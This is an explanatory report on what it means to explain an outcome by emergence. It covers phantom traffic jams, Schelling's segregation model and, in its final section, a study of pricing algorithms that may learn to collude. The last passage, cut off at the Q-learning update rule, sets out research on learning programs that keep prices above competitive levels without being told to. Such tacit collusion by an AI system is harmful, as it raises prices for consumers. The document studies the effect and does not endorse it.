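# Explaining by emergence: complex systems and the standards of explainable AI

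## What it means to explain an outcome by emergence

Emergence occurs when the parts of a system interact to produce a property or behaviour that none of them has alone. On a crowded motorway, for example, a cluster of stationary cars can form and travel backwards along the road at 15 or 20 km/h, even though the cars themselves only move forwards. The cluster moves backwards because cars pull away at its front while others brake and join at its back.

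A motorway full of cars is a complex system because its many parts act on one another, and the effects of what one part does can return to it through the others. Kim (2024), in *What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems?*, lists such feedback among the reasons why complex systems are hard to predict, along with nonlinearity (effects out of proportion to their causes) and the capacity to adapt. The motorway is also a multi-agent system. An agent is a person, robot or computer program that senses its situation and acts on it, as each driver does when responding to the gap ahead. If we include the speed limits, the cruise controls, the firms that programmed them and the authority that closes a lane for repairs, the motorway is a socio-technical system, in which people, organisations, rules and machines produce the outcome together.

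People often say that an outcome in a complex system "emerged". They now say this about artificial intelligence too, both about what a single model can do and about what many programs did together. How much this explains depends on what the speaker means by "emerged".

### Three uses of "emergent"

In its widest use, "emergence" covers any property of a whole that its parts lack. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergence* recounts, G. H. Lewes coined the term in 1875 to distinguish effects that one cannot calculate by adding up their causes from those that one can, which he called resultant. A sack of potatoes weighs more than any potato in it, but its weight is only a sum. A building gives shelter, which no brick does, and the shelter depends on how the bricks are arranged. A great many ordinary things have emergent properties in this wide sense.

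The philosopher Mark Bedau uses the term more narrowly, calling an outcome weakly emergent if it follows from the facts about the parts but can be derived only by simulation. The simulation is usually an agent-based model, a computer model that gives each agent a rule, lets the agents interact and records what the whole does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term more loosely, tying weak emergence to outcomes that are unpredictable or unexpected, with traffic jams among its examples. On that definition, emergence depends partly on the observer, since what surprises a driver may not surprise a traffic engineer. Rizi (2025), in *What is emergence, after all?*, proposes a criterion that doesn't depend on surprise, under which emergence is present where a coarse description that omits most of the detail still predicts what happens. Traffic seems to meet this criterion, at least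 roughly, because one can largely predict whether a road will jam from the number of cars per kilometre, without following any particular car.

In machine learning, "emergent" has come to mean an ability that appears unexpectedly once a model is large enough. Rizi assumes such abilities exist and compares them to temperature, which only a large collection of particles has. Other researchers dispute that they appear suddenly. Either way, this claim is of a different kind from the other two, because it is about how models of different sizes differ and someone can make it without mentioning any parts or how they interact.

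### Strong emergence and its price

Unlike these uses, strong emergence excludes an explanation by parts. An outcome is strongly emergent if nobody could derive it from the parts and their interactions, even with complete knowledge and unlimited computing power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* gives C. D. Broad's classic formulation from 1925, that the characteristic properties of the whole "cannot, even in theory, be deduced" from the most complete knowledge of the parts in isolation or in other wholes. Samuel Alexander had written in 1920 that one must accept life with "natural piety" and that it "admits no explanation", though on some readings his position was closer to weak emergence.

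On Broad's view of strong emergence, the parts still completely determine the whole, so the same elements in the same proportions and relations always have the same property. An observer can learn this connection from experience and predict the next case. But the law that links the arrangement to the property is a brute fact, with no further explanation. An investigator of an AI incident who took this view could report that this combination of programs yields this behaviour, but could never show how.

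There are reasons not to conclude too early that an outcome is strongly emergent. Broad thought the behaviour of chemical compounds was strongly emergent, though he allowed that science might one day reduce it to the physics of their components. A few years later, quantum mechanics began to explain chemical bonding, and the claim was dropped. Kim sees no need for strong emergence in neural networks, because the numbers in each layer determine the numbers in the next, and the same inputs under the same conditions give the same output. On Kim's account, people call a network a black box because they have little insight into what its numbers mean, which is a limit in their understanding. Kim writes about single networks. Connecting many of them adds interactions, often more than anyone can follow, but it is hard to see how it would add a new kind of cause.

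### A label for the outcome, or an account of it

A traffic engineer who calls a jam emergent may be classifying it as an outcome that arises from interaction among drivers rather than from a crash. The engineer may also be using the word as shorthand for an account already worked out, which derives the backward-moving wave from a stated density of cars and a stated rule for how drivers respond to the gap ahead. That account explains the jam, whereas the classification only identifies the kind of outcome that needs explaining. The two are easy to confuse because the engineer uses the same sentence for both.

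An emergence-based explanation derives a system-level outcome from stated parts, their rules and their interactions. Calling an outcome emergent without stating the interactions is a bare appeal to emergence. Bare appeals are common. Rizi complains that scientists use the term so imprecisely that it takes on a mystique, and Kim has collected descriptions of emergent behaviour in AI as "magic" and "alchemy".

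An old philosophical example of the same fault comes from a Molière comedy of 1673, in which examiners ask a medical candidate why opium makes people sleep and applaud when he answers that it has a dormitive virtue, a power to make people sleep. Elanor Taylor, in a chapter of Robertson and Wilson's *Levels of Explanation* (2024), sorts the complaints against this answer: it is circular if the virtue is merely the fact that opium puts people to sleep, mysterious if the virtue is something further, and lacking in causal detail. She still gives the answer some credit because it points to the opium rather than to the sleepers or their surroundings. A bare appeal to emergence deserves about the same credit. Someone told that "the jam emerged" has reason to study how drivers respond to one another before looking for a crash. That is useful if it is true, but it doesn't explain the jam.

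### What explanations have to supply

Philosophers of science disagree about what would turn the advice into an explanation. On one view, developed mainly by Carl Hempel in the mid-twentieth century, explaining an event means deriving it from general laws and the conditions at the time. But a derivation can work in both directions when an explanation works in only one. One can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the height of the sun, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that tall.

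James Woodward's account shows why a flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow and not the reverse. He defines a cause as something one could intervene on to change the effect. Shortening the pole shortens the shadow, but shading the ground does not change the pole. On this account, explaining an outcome means supporting counterfactuals, which are statements of what would have happened if something had been different.

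Many philosophers of biology also want an explanation to describe the mechanism behind an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) identifies four elements common to the leading definitions of a mechanism: a phenomenon, the parts responsible for it, how those parts interact, and how they are organised. A mechanistic explanation describes these elements and shows how the parts work together to produce the phenomenon. Some of these philosophers insist that a mechanism must work regularly, while others apply the term to a sequence that happened once, as when historians speak of the mechanism that led to the First World War. The broader use matters to accident investigators, who may need to explain a sequence that happened only once.

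*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) surveys work in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and finds that people usually ask why something happened rather than some alternative they had in mind, which Miller calls the foil. They expect an explanation to give one or two causes out of very many, not the complete cause, and statistics don't satisfy them without an underlying cause.

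Miller wrote for explainable AI (XAI), the field that tries to make the outputs and behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. He describes its aim as revealing the causes of an agent's decisions, where "decision" covers any output, from a classification to a choice of action. In practice, XAI usually explains one output of one model, such as why a program refused an applicant a loan or marked a scan as suspicious. The explainer can look for the features of the input that made the difference. A backward-moving jam doesn't come from a single decision that could be examined this way. Twenty drivers made thousands of small decisions, each easy to understand, and none was a decision to stop the traffic. Someone could explain every one of those decisions correctly without mentioning the jam.

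### Five questions

An emergence-based explanation of what an AI system did therefore has to meet several kinds of demands. The list below is this report's own, drawn from the accounts above.

1. Is the outcome real, and does the account describe it exactly?
2. Can one derive or reproduce the outcome from the stated parts and interactions?
3. Does the account say what would have changed the outcome?
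4. Does it rule out rivals, such as a single cause or a hidden director?
5. Does it answer the question of the person who asked?

The demand for an exact description comes from the mechanists, who decide what belongs to a mechanism by its relevance to the phenomenon, so a vague description of the phenomenon leaves the mechanism vague too. The second question draws on Hempel's derivations and the mechanists' parts, the third on Woodward's interventions, and the last on Miller's foils. The question about rivals arises instead because a derivation can be faultless and still describe something that did not happen. Robertson and Wilson give the example of a bushfire that either lightning or a discarded match may have started. Each would account for the fire, but very probably only one of them started it.

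### The traffic jam under the five questions

Phantom traffic jams, which form with no obvious cause such as an accident or a bottleneck, are well documented. *Traffic and Related Self-Driven Many-Particle Systems* reports that Treiterer used aerial photographs to show that they exist, in work from 1966 and 1974. A test track allows a more exact description. In *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*, Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013) put between 10 and 40 identical small cars on a 314-metre circle inside a baseball stadium in Nagoya and tracked every car with a laser scanner. The drivers were students, told to drive safely in their own manner at a target speed of 30 km/h. Traffic flowed with 25 cars and jammed with 28 or more. In a session with 30 cars, a cluster of stopped or nearly stopped cars moved backwards round the circle at about 20 km/h. The threshold lies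 between 0.08 and 0.09 cars per metre, or roughly one car for every 11 to 13 metres of road.

These figures come mostly from the second of two days. On the first day, speeds did not fluctuate more as the track filled, even with 40 cars on it. Tadaki and colleagues kept only that day's warm-up sessions for the rest of their analysis, because the drivers seemed to have been extremely cautious. If that explanation is right, the excluded sessions are still informative, since they suggest that crowding produces a jam only when people drive in a certain way. A sceptic may still object to setting aside inconvenient results.

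Several rules for how individual drivers behave produce the wave. One of the simplest is the optimal velocity model, in which a driver's acceleration is *k* × [*V*(gap) − speed], where *V*(gap) is the speed the driver wants at the current distance from the car ahead and *k* measures how quickly the driver corrects. Because the correction takes time, a driver who closes in on a slower car brakes to below that car's speed, and the driver behind has to brake harder still. In dense traffic the disturbance grows from car to car until somebody stops, while on an open road the extra gaps absorb it. *Agents for Traffic Simulation (2008)* describes a run of a more elaborate rule, the Intelligent Driver Model, on a simulated ring road. Stop-and-go waves formed by themselves and travelled backwards at about 15 km/h, which is also their typical speed on real motorways such as the A9 near Munich.

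That success is only partial. In *Traffic Experiment Reveals the Nature of Car-Following*, Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2014) sent a column of 25 cars down a straight suburban road in Hefei, with the leading driver holding a steady speed, and measured how much each car's speed varied. At all but the lowest speeds, the variation rose quickly over the first cars and then more slowly towards the back. In four standard models, including the Intelligent Driver Model, it rose slowly at first and then ever faster. In these models each steady speed has one fixed gap, but real drivers let the gap vary. One car kept to about 25 km/h while the distance to the car ahead went from around 15 metres to more than 30. When Jiang and colleagues let the preferred gap vary at random, the simulated variation rose along the column in the same pattern as in the experiment.

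A rule can reproduce the jam, including its speed, and still be wrong about how drivers behave. Philosophers call such an account a how-possibly explanation, because it shows how an outcome could arise without showing that it did arise that way. The correction refuted the particular rule, but not the general idea that delayed reactions amplify small disturbances in dense traffic.

There is unusually direct evidence about what would have changed the outcome. The Nagoya sessions show that fewer cars would have, although near the threshold, with 28 to 30 cars, both smooth and jammed flow occurred, so the number of cars alone did not determine the result. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (Stern, Cui and colleagues, 2017) describes three experiments that changed how a single car was driven. In each, 21 or 22 cars drove round a 260-metre ring until waves had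 formed and continued for at least 45 seconds. One car then began to hold the average speed of the traffic as closely as safety allowed, instead of speeding up to the car in front and braking. The waves died away, fuel consumption fell by up to 40% and the flow of cars rose by up to 15%. In one of the experiments, a trained driver controlled the car's speed by hand.

Stern and colleagues told the other drivers to concentrate on catching up whenever a gap opened, so that nobody else would smooth the wave. The instruction isolates the effect of the one car, but it also encourages the habit that feeds the waves, so ordinary drivers may need less calming. One car could end the jam although no single car had caused it. This matters for blame, because being able to stop an outcome does not show that someone produced it.

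The most serious rival explanation is a hidden bottleneck. Jiang and colleagues report that some traffic engineers believe every jam has one, and that a phantom jam is merely a jam whose cause nobody has looked far enough to find. The experimenters in Nagoya removed the pitching mound and the artificial turf and covered the base positions with grey sheets, so that no feature of the track would make drivers slow down at one spot. On a ring, a disturbance that travels round reaches the same cars again, but the column in Hefei was on a straight road, and the cars at its rear still sometimes stopped when the leader drove slowly. The drivers' instructions also show that nobody was directing the jam. A single clumsy driver is harder to exclude, because some driver always brakes first. But small disturbances also arose with 25 cars on the circle and died out, so the braking is at most a trigger.

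All this shows that a jam can form without a bottleneck, but finding out whether last Friday's jam on a given motorway had one requires evidence from that road on that day. Experiments and models establish what a kind of system can do, not what happened on a particular occasion, and most questions about AI incidents concern a particular occasion.

Whether the explanation answers the person who asked depends on the foil. A driver who asks why traffic stopped when there was no crash gets a good answer: the road was so full that ordinary braking grew into a standstill. A planner who asks why the road jams on Fridays rather than Sundays also gets a good answer, if Fridays are busier. Both answers are compatible with an account of who braked when, just as a changing climate and a lightning strike can both explain a bushfire, in another of Robertson and Wilson's examples. Someone who asks why the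 jam began at this bridge and not a kilometre further on learns very little, because that depended on fluctuations that nobody recorded. An insurer who asks which driver is liable for a collision at the tail of the jam is asking about one person's conduct. The density of the traffic may or may not excuse that driver, but the insurer will need to know how closely the driver was following and when the brake lights came on.

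## Schelling's model of segregation

In papers published in 1969 and 1971, the economist Thomas Schelling asked how segregated a city could become if nobody in it wanted segregation. He knew that organised discrimination and differences in income separated people in American cities, but he set both aside to study a third process, in which people choose where to live partly based on who already lives there.

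Schelling's model has two kinds of household and one rule. Each household checks what share of its neighbours are of its own kind, and if the share is too low, it moves to the nearest place where the share is high enough. No household looks beyond its immediate neighbours or plans ahead.

### A row of twelve households

Schelling's rule is simple enough to work through on paper with a row of twelve households of two kinds, A and B. Each household counts the two households on each side as its neighbours, or fewer near the ends of the row, and wants at least a third of them to be of its own kind. A household with four neighbours therefore needs at least two of its own kind, while one with two or three neighbours needs at least one. Whenever some households are discontented, one of them, chosen at random, moves to the nearest place between two others that would satisfy it, and the rest shift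 along to make room.

Suppose the two kinds alternate. Everyone is content, so nobody moves. Then the fifth and sixth households swap houses for a reason unrelated to their neighbours.

| What happens | The row afterwards | Discontented |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A B A B A B A B A B A B | nobody |
| The fifth and sixth exchange houses | A B A B B A A B A B A B | 3rd, 5th, 6th, 8th |
| The third moves one place left | A A B B B A A B A B A B | 6th, 8th |
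| The eighth moves two places left | A A B B B B A A A B A B | 10th |
| The tenth moves one place right | A A B B B B A A A A B B | nobody |

The exchange leaves the third household, an A, with only one A among its four neighbours. It moves one place to the left, where one of its three neighbours is an A, which is enough to satisfy it. This move also satisfies the fifth household, which therefore never has to move. The eighth household, a B, can then choose between two equally near places, and in the table it goes left. When it leaves, the tenth household, which had been content from the beginning, loses a B neighbour and moves too.

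No next-door neighbours were alike at the start, but eight of the eleven pairs were alike at the end. Yet all twelve households had been content with the original row and would be content with it again. The details of the final row depended on chance. If the eighth household had moved right instead of left, the row could have ended in blocks of two, three, four and three.

Schelling's better-known version uses a board on which each household has up to eight neighbours and some squares stay empty so that households can move. Uri Wilensky's 1997 version for the NetLogo modelling program starts from a random mixture, in which about half of a typical household's neighbours are like it. If every household wants at least 30% of its neighbours to be like it, the average household ends up with about 70%.

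### Outcomes that one can derive only by simulation

In the table, we find the final row by going through the moves in order. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, uses the need for such a step-by-step procedure to define weak emergence. Take a system S whose parts change according to a rule D, which he calls the microdynamic. A large-scale state P of S is weakly emergent if and only if one can derive P from D and the external conditions of S, but only by simulation, which means applying D repeatedly and seeing whether P appears. The external conditions include the starting arrangement and any chance events along the way, such as which household the draw picks.

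Bedau's main example is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. Some patterns are easy to predict indefinitely, but the R pentomino, a group of five living cells, grows and scatters debris for 1,103 steps before it settles down. As far as anyone knows, the only way to discover that it stops growing is to run the game. Bedau insists that this is not due to human weakness, because if no shortcut exists, even a being of unlimited intelligence would have to go through the steps, though it would do so faster.

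In *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?*, Bedau (2008) also regards such derivations as explanations. He describes the method as "crawling the causal web", following local causes to their local effects until the large-scale pattern appears. He mentions Schelling in a note. Schelling's model leaves out almost everything about real neighbourhoods, but a robust pattern may depend on only a few features of a system. If so, a model with only those features can explain how segregation can result. Bedau adds that one can check the features themselves, for instance by finding out whether people know who their neighbours are.

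Bedau's earlier paper is more cautious about what people learn from such a derivation. The derivation can be too long and too full of accidental detail for anyone to take in, and it can hide a simpler explanation on a larger scale. Even for the row of twelve, the table fully explains how this row came about, but someone could check every line without understanding why blocks form in most other runs too.

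### What counts as emergent

Huneman (2008), in *Emergence Made Ontological?*, argues that a definition of emergence in terms of derivations doesn't depend on the mathematics of the day. He calls a process incompressible if no calculation reaches its later states faster than running it, and he cites a result by Buss, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis on collections of simple automata. At every step, a global rule uses the number of automata in each state to set a signal, 0 or 1, which all the automata receive. If the rule doesn't refer to any particular state by name, one can predict the future of the collection in a time that grows only as a power of the size of the problem. If it does, prediction can belong to a class of problems for which computer scientists believe no such fast method exists. The difference between the two cases is mathematical and doesn't depend on who is predicting. The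 result shows that some systems very probably have no shortcut, but Huneman's argument leaves open whether Schelling's model is one of them.

Huneman also departs from the common view of emergence as a relation between a whole and its parts. He applies the term to processes, because a cluster in Schelling's model remains the same cluster while households join and leave it. If all the cells in a row switch between black and white at every step, they form a pattern that no single cell has. This pattern is not emergent, because checking whether *n* is odd or even is enough to know the row's state at step *n*. The same blinking pattern is emergent when it appears at the end of a long process of imitation that nobody can shorten. By this test, the alternating row of households was not emergent at the start, since checking each household shows that none will move.

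Bedau's definition is also too broad because it includes disordered states. Many final states in the Game of Life are random scatters of cells that one can reach only by simulation. These count as weakly emergent, although nobody would ask for an explanation of them. In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Berenstain adds a second condition, that the state must be algorithmically compressible, meaning that some description of it is shorter than a list of every cell. On a large board in Schelling's model, stating where the clusters begin and end takes less space than listing every square, but a random mixture has no shorter description.

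The repair removes little besides pure noise, as Berenstain intends. She sets no minimum for how much shorter the description must be. Compressibility also doesn't favour segregation over other kinds of order. One can describe the alternating row in full as "A B, six times", which is shorter than any description of the blocks that replaced it. Her condition identifies which outcomes are orderly enough to be worth explaining, but the explanation still has to come from the rule.

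Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, attacks an assumption that Bedau and Huneman share. Both rely on what Stephen Wolfram named computational irreducibility, meaning that no method reaches a result faster than the process itself, and both take it to guarantee that nobody can predict the result. Tabatabaei Ghomi examines several ways of making the idea precise and finds that each rules out only perfect prediction. One version rests on Turing's proof that no single program can tell, for every possible input, whether a computation will ever stop. Many programs could still each give the right answer over a wide range of inputs. Another version compares how fast the running times of different methods grow, but such comparisons are decisive only as the problem becomes infinitely large. A third is based on problems too hard to solve exactly, but people routinely find good approximate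 answers to these, for example when they plan the seating at a wedding.

An irreducible system can be predictable when described in less detail. Tabatabaei Ghomi cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who merged neighbouring cells of an irreducible automaton into larger ones and found that the coarser version could follow a rule with an easily predictable outcome. This poses a dilemma for anyone who defines emergence by irreducibility. If only perfect prediction counts, every physical process is emergent, because science never predicts anything perfectly. If good prediction is enough, irreducibility does not guarantee that an emergent outcome is unpredictable.

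Schelling's board fits this criticism well. Before a run, it is very hard to predict whether a particular square will end up inside a cluster of As, but someone who has watched ten runs can predict roughly what share of like neighbours the eleventh will produce. That share is what people have in mind when they say that mild preferences lead to segregation. However, predicting it from earlier runs is not the same as deriving it, and for about forty years nobody had a rigorous derivation.

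### A proof in place of a simulation

In *An Analysis of One-Dimensional Schelling Segregation* (2012), Christina Brandt, Nicole Immorlica, Gautam Kamath and Robert Kleinberg studied the model on a ring instead of a board. They placed *n* households at random round the ring. Each household is happy if at least half of its 2*w* nearest neighbours, *w* on either side, are of its own kind. At each step, two unhappy households of opposite kinds, chosen at random, swap places. Brandt and her colleagues proved that when the moves stop, the average length of the blocks of like households doesn't depend on *n* and grows no faster than a fixed power of *w*. For the same *w*, a ring of a million households therefore ends with blocks about as long as those on a ring of ten thousand. The four describe the result as nearly integrated, contrary to what earlier approximate analyses had suggested.

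One step of the argument concerns *w* + 1 households of the same kind living side by side. Each has the *w* others within its range, which is half of its 2*w* neighbours, so none of them will want to leave, whatever happens around them. Such a block is permanent, and no block of the other kind can spread through it. The rest of the proof shows that permanent blocks of both kinds form all round the ring, at distances that depend on *w* but not on *n*, so they limit how long a block of either kind can grow. In the row of twelve, where *w* is 2, the three Bs that come together after the first move form a permanent block.

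The proof has an awkward consequence for Bedau's definition, which depends on whether a derivation without simulation exists, not on whether anyone has found it. If the proof counts as such a derivation, the typical length of the blocks was never weakly emergent, even in the decades when everyone had to simulate it. Bedau admits that claims of weak emergence usually rest on evidence rather than proof, but the evidence is mostly that people have looked for a shortcut and not found one. The exact final position of every household may still be weakly emergent, since the proof doesn't supply it.

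With the proof, the explanation is still an explanation by emergence, because the proof derives the blocks from the households, their rule and their exchanges. It also shows why the blocks form in nearly every run, which the list of moves could not. An outcome can therefore have a good emergence-based explanation without being weakly emergent. Having to simulate limits how people can derive an outcome, and they usually understand more from a shorter derivation where one exists.

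### Growing a pattern and explaining it

Many social scientists who build agent-based models have a different standard for explanation. In a 1999 paper on what he called generative social science, Joshua Epstein argued that explaining a social pattern requires growing it, which means putting agents with stated rules into a stated environment and showing that the pattern forms. His motto is that if you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence. For Epstein, an economist's proof that a segregated city is stable, in the sense that nobody in it would gain by moving, leaves out how a mixed city could become segregated. This objection applies less to the proof by Brandt and colleagues because it follows the exchanges from a random start.

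Epstein was impatient with talk of emergence beyond this. Huneman quotes his attack on the claim that no description of an individual bee can explain the hive. Epstein replies that a proper description of a bee includes how it behaves towards other bees, so if a crowd of model bees doesn't produce a hive, the modeller has described the bee wrongly. On this view, everything in an agent-based model follows from the agents' rules, so either all of it is emergent or none of it is. Huneman answers that Epstein confuses two senses of "follow". Every final state follows from the rules in the sense that letting the agents act produces it. Some final states can also be derived by a shortcut from an earlier state of the whole system, and Huneman reserves the word "emergent" for those that can't.

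Epstein seems to have the stronger argument about explanation. Someone who wants to know why the blocks form needs the households' rule, including how they respond to one another, and learns little more from hearing that no shortcut exists. The warning about the bee is also useful in practice. If we describe a household in Schelling's model only as "tolerant", we leave out the part of the rule that produces the blocks, which is that the household moves when its neighbours change.

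Growing a pattern is not enough to explain a case of it, because different rules can grow the same pattern. Epstein himself presented growing the pattern as a necessary condition, not a sufficient one. Romans Pancs and Nicolaas Vriend (2007), in *Schelling's Spatial Proximity Model of Segregation Revisited*, gave every agent a strict preference for a perfectly mixed neighbourhood and found that the board could still become segregated. It would also become segregated if everyone detested the other kind, or if a landlord assigned the squares. A modeller who has grown segregation from mild preferences therefore has a how-possibly explanation, and needs evidence about people to choose between that rule and the others. Till Grüne-Yanoff made this objection to artificial societies in general in *The Explanatory Potential of Artificial Societies* (2009), arguing that they often cannot provide full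 explanations because nobody has validated the models, or nobody can.

A how-possibly explanation can still change what people are entitled to conclude. Schelling's model shows that we can't infer from a city's segregation alone that its residents want to live apart. The model doesn't have to be true of any city to show this, but its rule has to be one that people could follow.

### Do real households follow the rule?

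Schelling assumed that a household is equally content with any share of neighbours from its own group above a minimum, and discontented with any share below it. William Clark (1991) compared this assumption with surveys of the mixture of neighbours Americans preferred. The answers did not fit Schelling's assumption, but Clark concluded that a stable mixed neighbourhood was still unlikely, because black and white respondents preferred mixtures that were too different.

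Elizabeth Bruch and Robert Mare raised a more serious doubt in *Neighborhood Choice and Neighborhood Change* (2006). They too used survey data, in which people responded to imaginary neighbourhoods with different proportions of black and white residents, and found that the responses changed gradually with the proportions. Their simulations produced high segregation when preferences had thresholds but little when preferences were gradual. They concluded that preferences about race may not be enough to account for the segregation of American cities.

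Models of this type commonly set the probability of choosing neighbourhood *j* to exp(*b* × *s*ⱼ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all available neighbourhoods, where *s*ⱼ is the share of the chooser's own group in *j* and *b* measures how strongly that share counts. When *b* is small, people move almost at random, and enough of them move into areas where they are in the minority to keep those areas mixed. When *b* is large, nearly everyone picks the neighbourhood with the highest share of their own group, and the groups separate.

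Arnout van de Rijt, David Siegel and Michael Macy (2009) used this point in their reply to argue that gradual preferences also lead to segregation, provided that people respond reliably enough to small differences between neighbourhoods. Bruch and Mare answered in the same issue of the journal. The exchange weakened the claim that segregation depends entirely on a threshold, and it shifted the question to how much chance there is in real decisions about where to live, which can't be determined from the shape of people's preferences alone. Yu Xie and Xiang Zhou (2012) later pointed out that people also differ in how tolerant they are. When they gave the white residents in a simulation different degrees of tolerance, as the survey answers suggested, the simulation settled at a lower level of segregation than when all the white residents were equally tolerant.

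Evidence about what people did is more favourable to Schelling than what they told interviewers. David Card, Alexandre Mas and Jesse Rothstein studied American neighbourhoods between 1970 and 2000 in *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation* (2008). In most cities, the white population of a neighbourhood began to fall sharply once the minority share passed a certain point, typically between 5% and 20%. Schelling had predicted such tipping points in a related model. But the census figures don't show why white families left. They may have disliked their new neighbours, or expected house prices to fall because other people would dislike them.

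None of these studies rules out the processes that Schelling set aside. Richard Rothstein (2017), in *The Color of Law*, documents how American governments built separate public housing for black and white families and refused to insure mortgages in or near black neighbourhoods. In a city with that history, officials created part of the segregation deliberately. Schelling's process may have sharpened the divisions afterwards or maintained them after the laws changed. Working out how much policy and Schelling's process each contributed takes records as well as models.

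### The charge that emergence explains nothing

Critics object to the word "emergence" regardless of the evidence about any particular city. Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Futility of Emergence*, argues that on the usual definition, high-level behaviour arising from the interaction of many low-level elements, everything larger than a quark is emergent. Calling intelligence emergent therefore gives people no new predictions, and the hypothesis has no internal parts that they could adjust to see what changes. He considers it harmful because it feels like an answer, so people stop looking for one. He accepts the phrase "emerges from" when it introduces a specific model that can be judged on its merits.

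The philosopher John Heil makes a similar charge in *Emergence explains nothing and is bad science*. He says that the word "emergence" hides ignorance and leads people to mistake a gap in their explanations for a gap in reality. He also observes that the rival accounts of emergence seem to be about entirely different phenomena, whereas philosophers who disagree about causation can at least point to the same uncontroversial examples. Schelling's model supports this observation. Its clusters are emergent if emergence means a property that no household has alone. They are doubtful cases if it means an outcome that one can derive only by simulation, and plainly not emergent if it means an outcome that nobody could derive even in principle.

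Defenders of the word "emergence" mostly accept that it is not an explanation and say it was never meant to be one. *Reply to The Futility of Emergence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares it to calling a computer program recursive, meaning that the program applies itself to smaller versions of the problem. Nobody could write the program from that description, but a programmer who hears it knows what kind of structure to look for. Similarly, the post argues, someone who hears that consciousness is emergent learns that it comes from how neurons interact and that single neurons don't have it. A commenter objects that this definition is too broad. A brain weighs more than a kilogram and none of its neurons does, so weighing more than a kilogram would also be emergent. The usual remedy is to require that the property be of a new kind, but that brings back the vagueness Yudkowsky complained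 about.

Others defend the word "emergent" as a description of order that nobody designed or commands, such as the prices in a market without a planning office. This gives the word some content, because it serves as a warning against assuming that somebody is behind every pattern.

Suppose a resident asks a city official why the city is segregated, and the official answers that the segregation is emergent. If the official means that nobody arranged it, the answer could be false, and in many American cities housing authority records would show that it is. To that extent, the defenders are right that the word can be informative. But it rules out central direction only if the speaker uses it that way, and many of the definitions above don't mention direction.

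The criticism holds for everything else the resident might want to know. The official's answer doesn't indicate how segregated to expect the city to be or what would make it less so. It doesn't even distinguish a segregated city from a mixed one. The row of twelve starts in perfect alternation and ends in blocks, and both patterns are properties of the whole row that no single household has. "Emergent" describes both equally well, so it cannot explain why the row ended up in blocks rather than alternating.

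Schelling's rule implies that the alternating row lasts until something disturbs it, and it shows why the blocks last afterwards. It also has the adjustable parts that Yudkowsky asked for, since one can change the share of similar neighbours that a household demands, or how many neighbours it counts, and work out the result. His complaint therefore holds against a bare appeal to emergence but not against the model, and he himself makes an exception for "emerges from". Heil demands that people show in concrete detail how simple parts give rise to complex wholes. The model does this for the board, though not yet for any city.

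### The five questions

Segregation occurs both on the board and in real cities, but the patterns can differ. On the board, it is measured exactly by the average share of like neighbours, which can be high even when the board is a patchwork of small clusters. Segregated districts in real cities usually stretch for miles. On the ring, as the proof shows, the blocks stay short however large the population is. Someone who wants to explain the segregation of a whole side of a city has to say which of these patterns the model is supposed to reproduce.

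The second question has a good answer for the board, because simulation reproduces the pattern from the rule. The answer for the ring is better because there is also a proof.

The model can also be used to find what would have changed the outcome. *Digital Morphogenesis via Schelling Segregation* (George Barmpalias, Richard Elwes and Andy Lewis-Pye, 2014) extended the analysis of the ring to other levels of demand. If households want less than about 35% of their neighbours to be like them, hardly anyone moves. Between that level and a half, the blocks become very long, growing exponentially with the number of neighbours that each household counts. At exactly a half they are much shorter, so over that range making people more demanding reduces segregation. When people are fairly tolerant, only a few places on the ring contain anyone discontented, and a block that starts in one of them can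 spread a long way before it meets another. When everyone demands half, blocks start almost everywhere at once and soon run into each other. The ring is too simple to guide housing policy, but without the model few people would have thought to ask whether a campaign for a little more tolerance could increase segregation.

Schelling's model is weakest at ruling out rival explanations. There are none on the checkerboard, because the modeller wrote the rule and knows that no one is directing the moves. In a city, public policy, income, estate agents and open hostility could also explain segregation. Several of these could produce the same map, so a match between the simulated map and the real one doesn't show which explanation is right. Surveys, records of who moved where and archives of official decisions can narrow the choice.

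Again, how well the explanation serves the person asking depends on the foil. If someone asks why a city is so divided when most of its residents say they would accept a mixed street, Schelling's model answers directly, provided the residents behave roughly as the rule assumes. The rule can't explain why the north side became white and the south side black, rather than the reverse, because it treats the two groups alike. A family that asks why a bank refused it a mortgage in 1955 is asking about a decision somebody made, probably under a written policy. An account of how tolerant households sort themselves into blocks would not answer that question, even if it were true of the rest of the city.

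## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Quite different processes can keep prices high when programs set them, just as several rules can produce the same segregated map. Researchers can stop a program's run, change one thing and start it again, which they can't do with real households.

Sellers collude when they keep prices above the competitive level instead of undercutting each other. People usually have to talk to do this, so competition law mostly targets explicit agreements. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) asked whether pricing programs could collude without being told to cooperate or having any way to communicate.

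### How the programs learn

In the main experiment, two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. In each period, both simultaneously choose one of 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. The competitive price is about 1.47, where neither seller can earn more in that period by changing its price alone. A single owner of both sellers would charge about 1.92, the monopoly price.

Each seller uses Q-learning, a method of estimating by trial and error what each action is worth. The program keeps a table with a row for every state and a column for every price. The state *s* is the pair of prices from the previous period, so there are 225 rows and 3,375 entries. The entry Q(*s*, *a*) estimates the total profit, now and later, from charging price *a* in state *s* and choosing well afterwards. After each period the program changes one entry:

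Q(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α) × Q(*s*, *a*) + α × [π + δ × max Q(*s*′, *a*′)]

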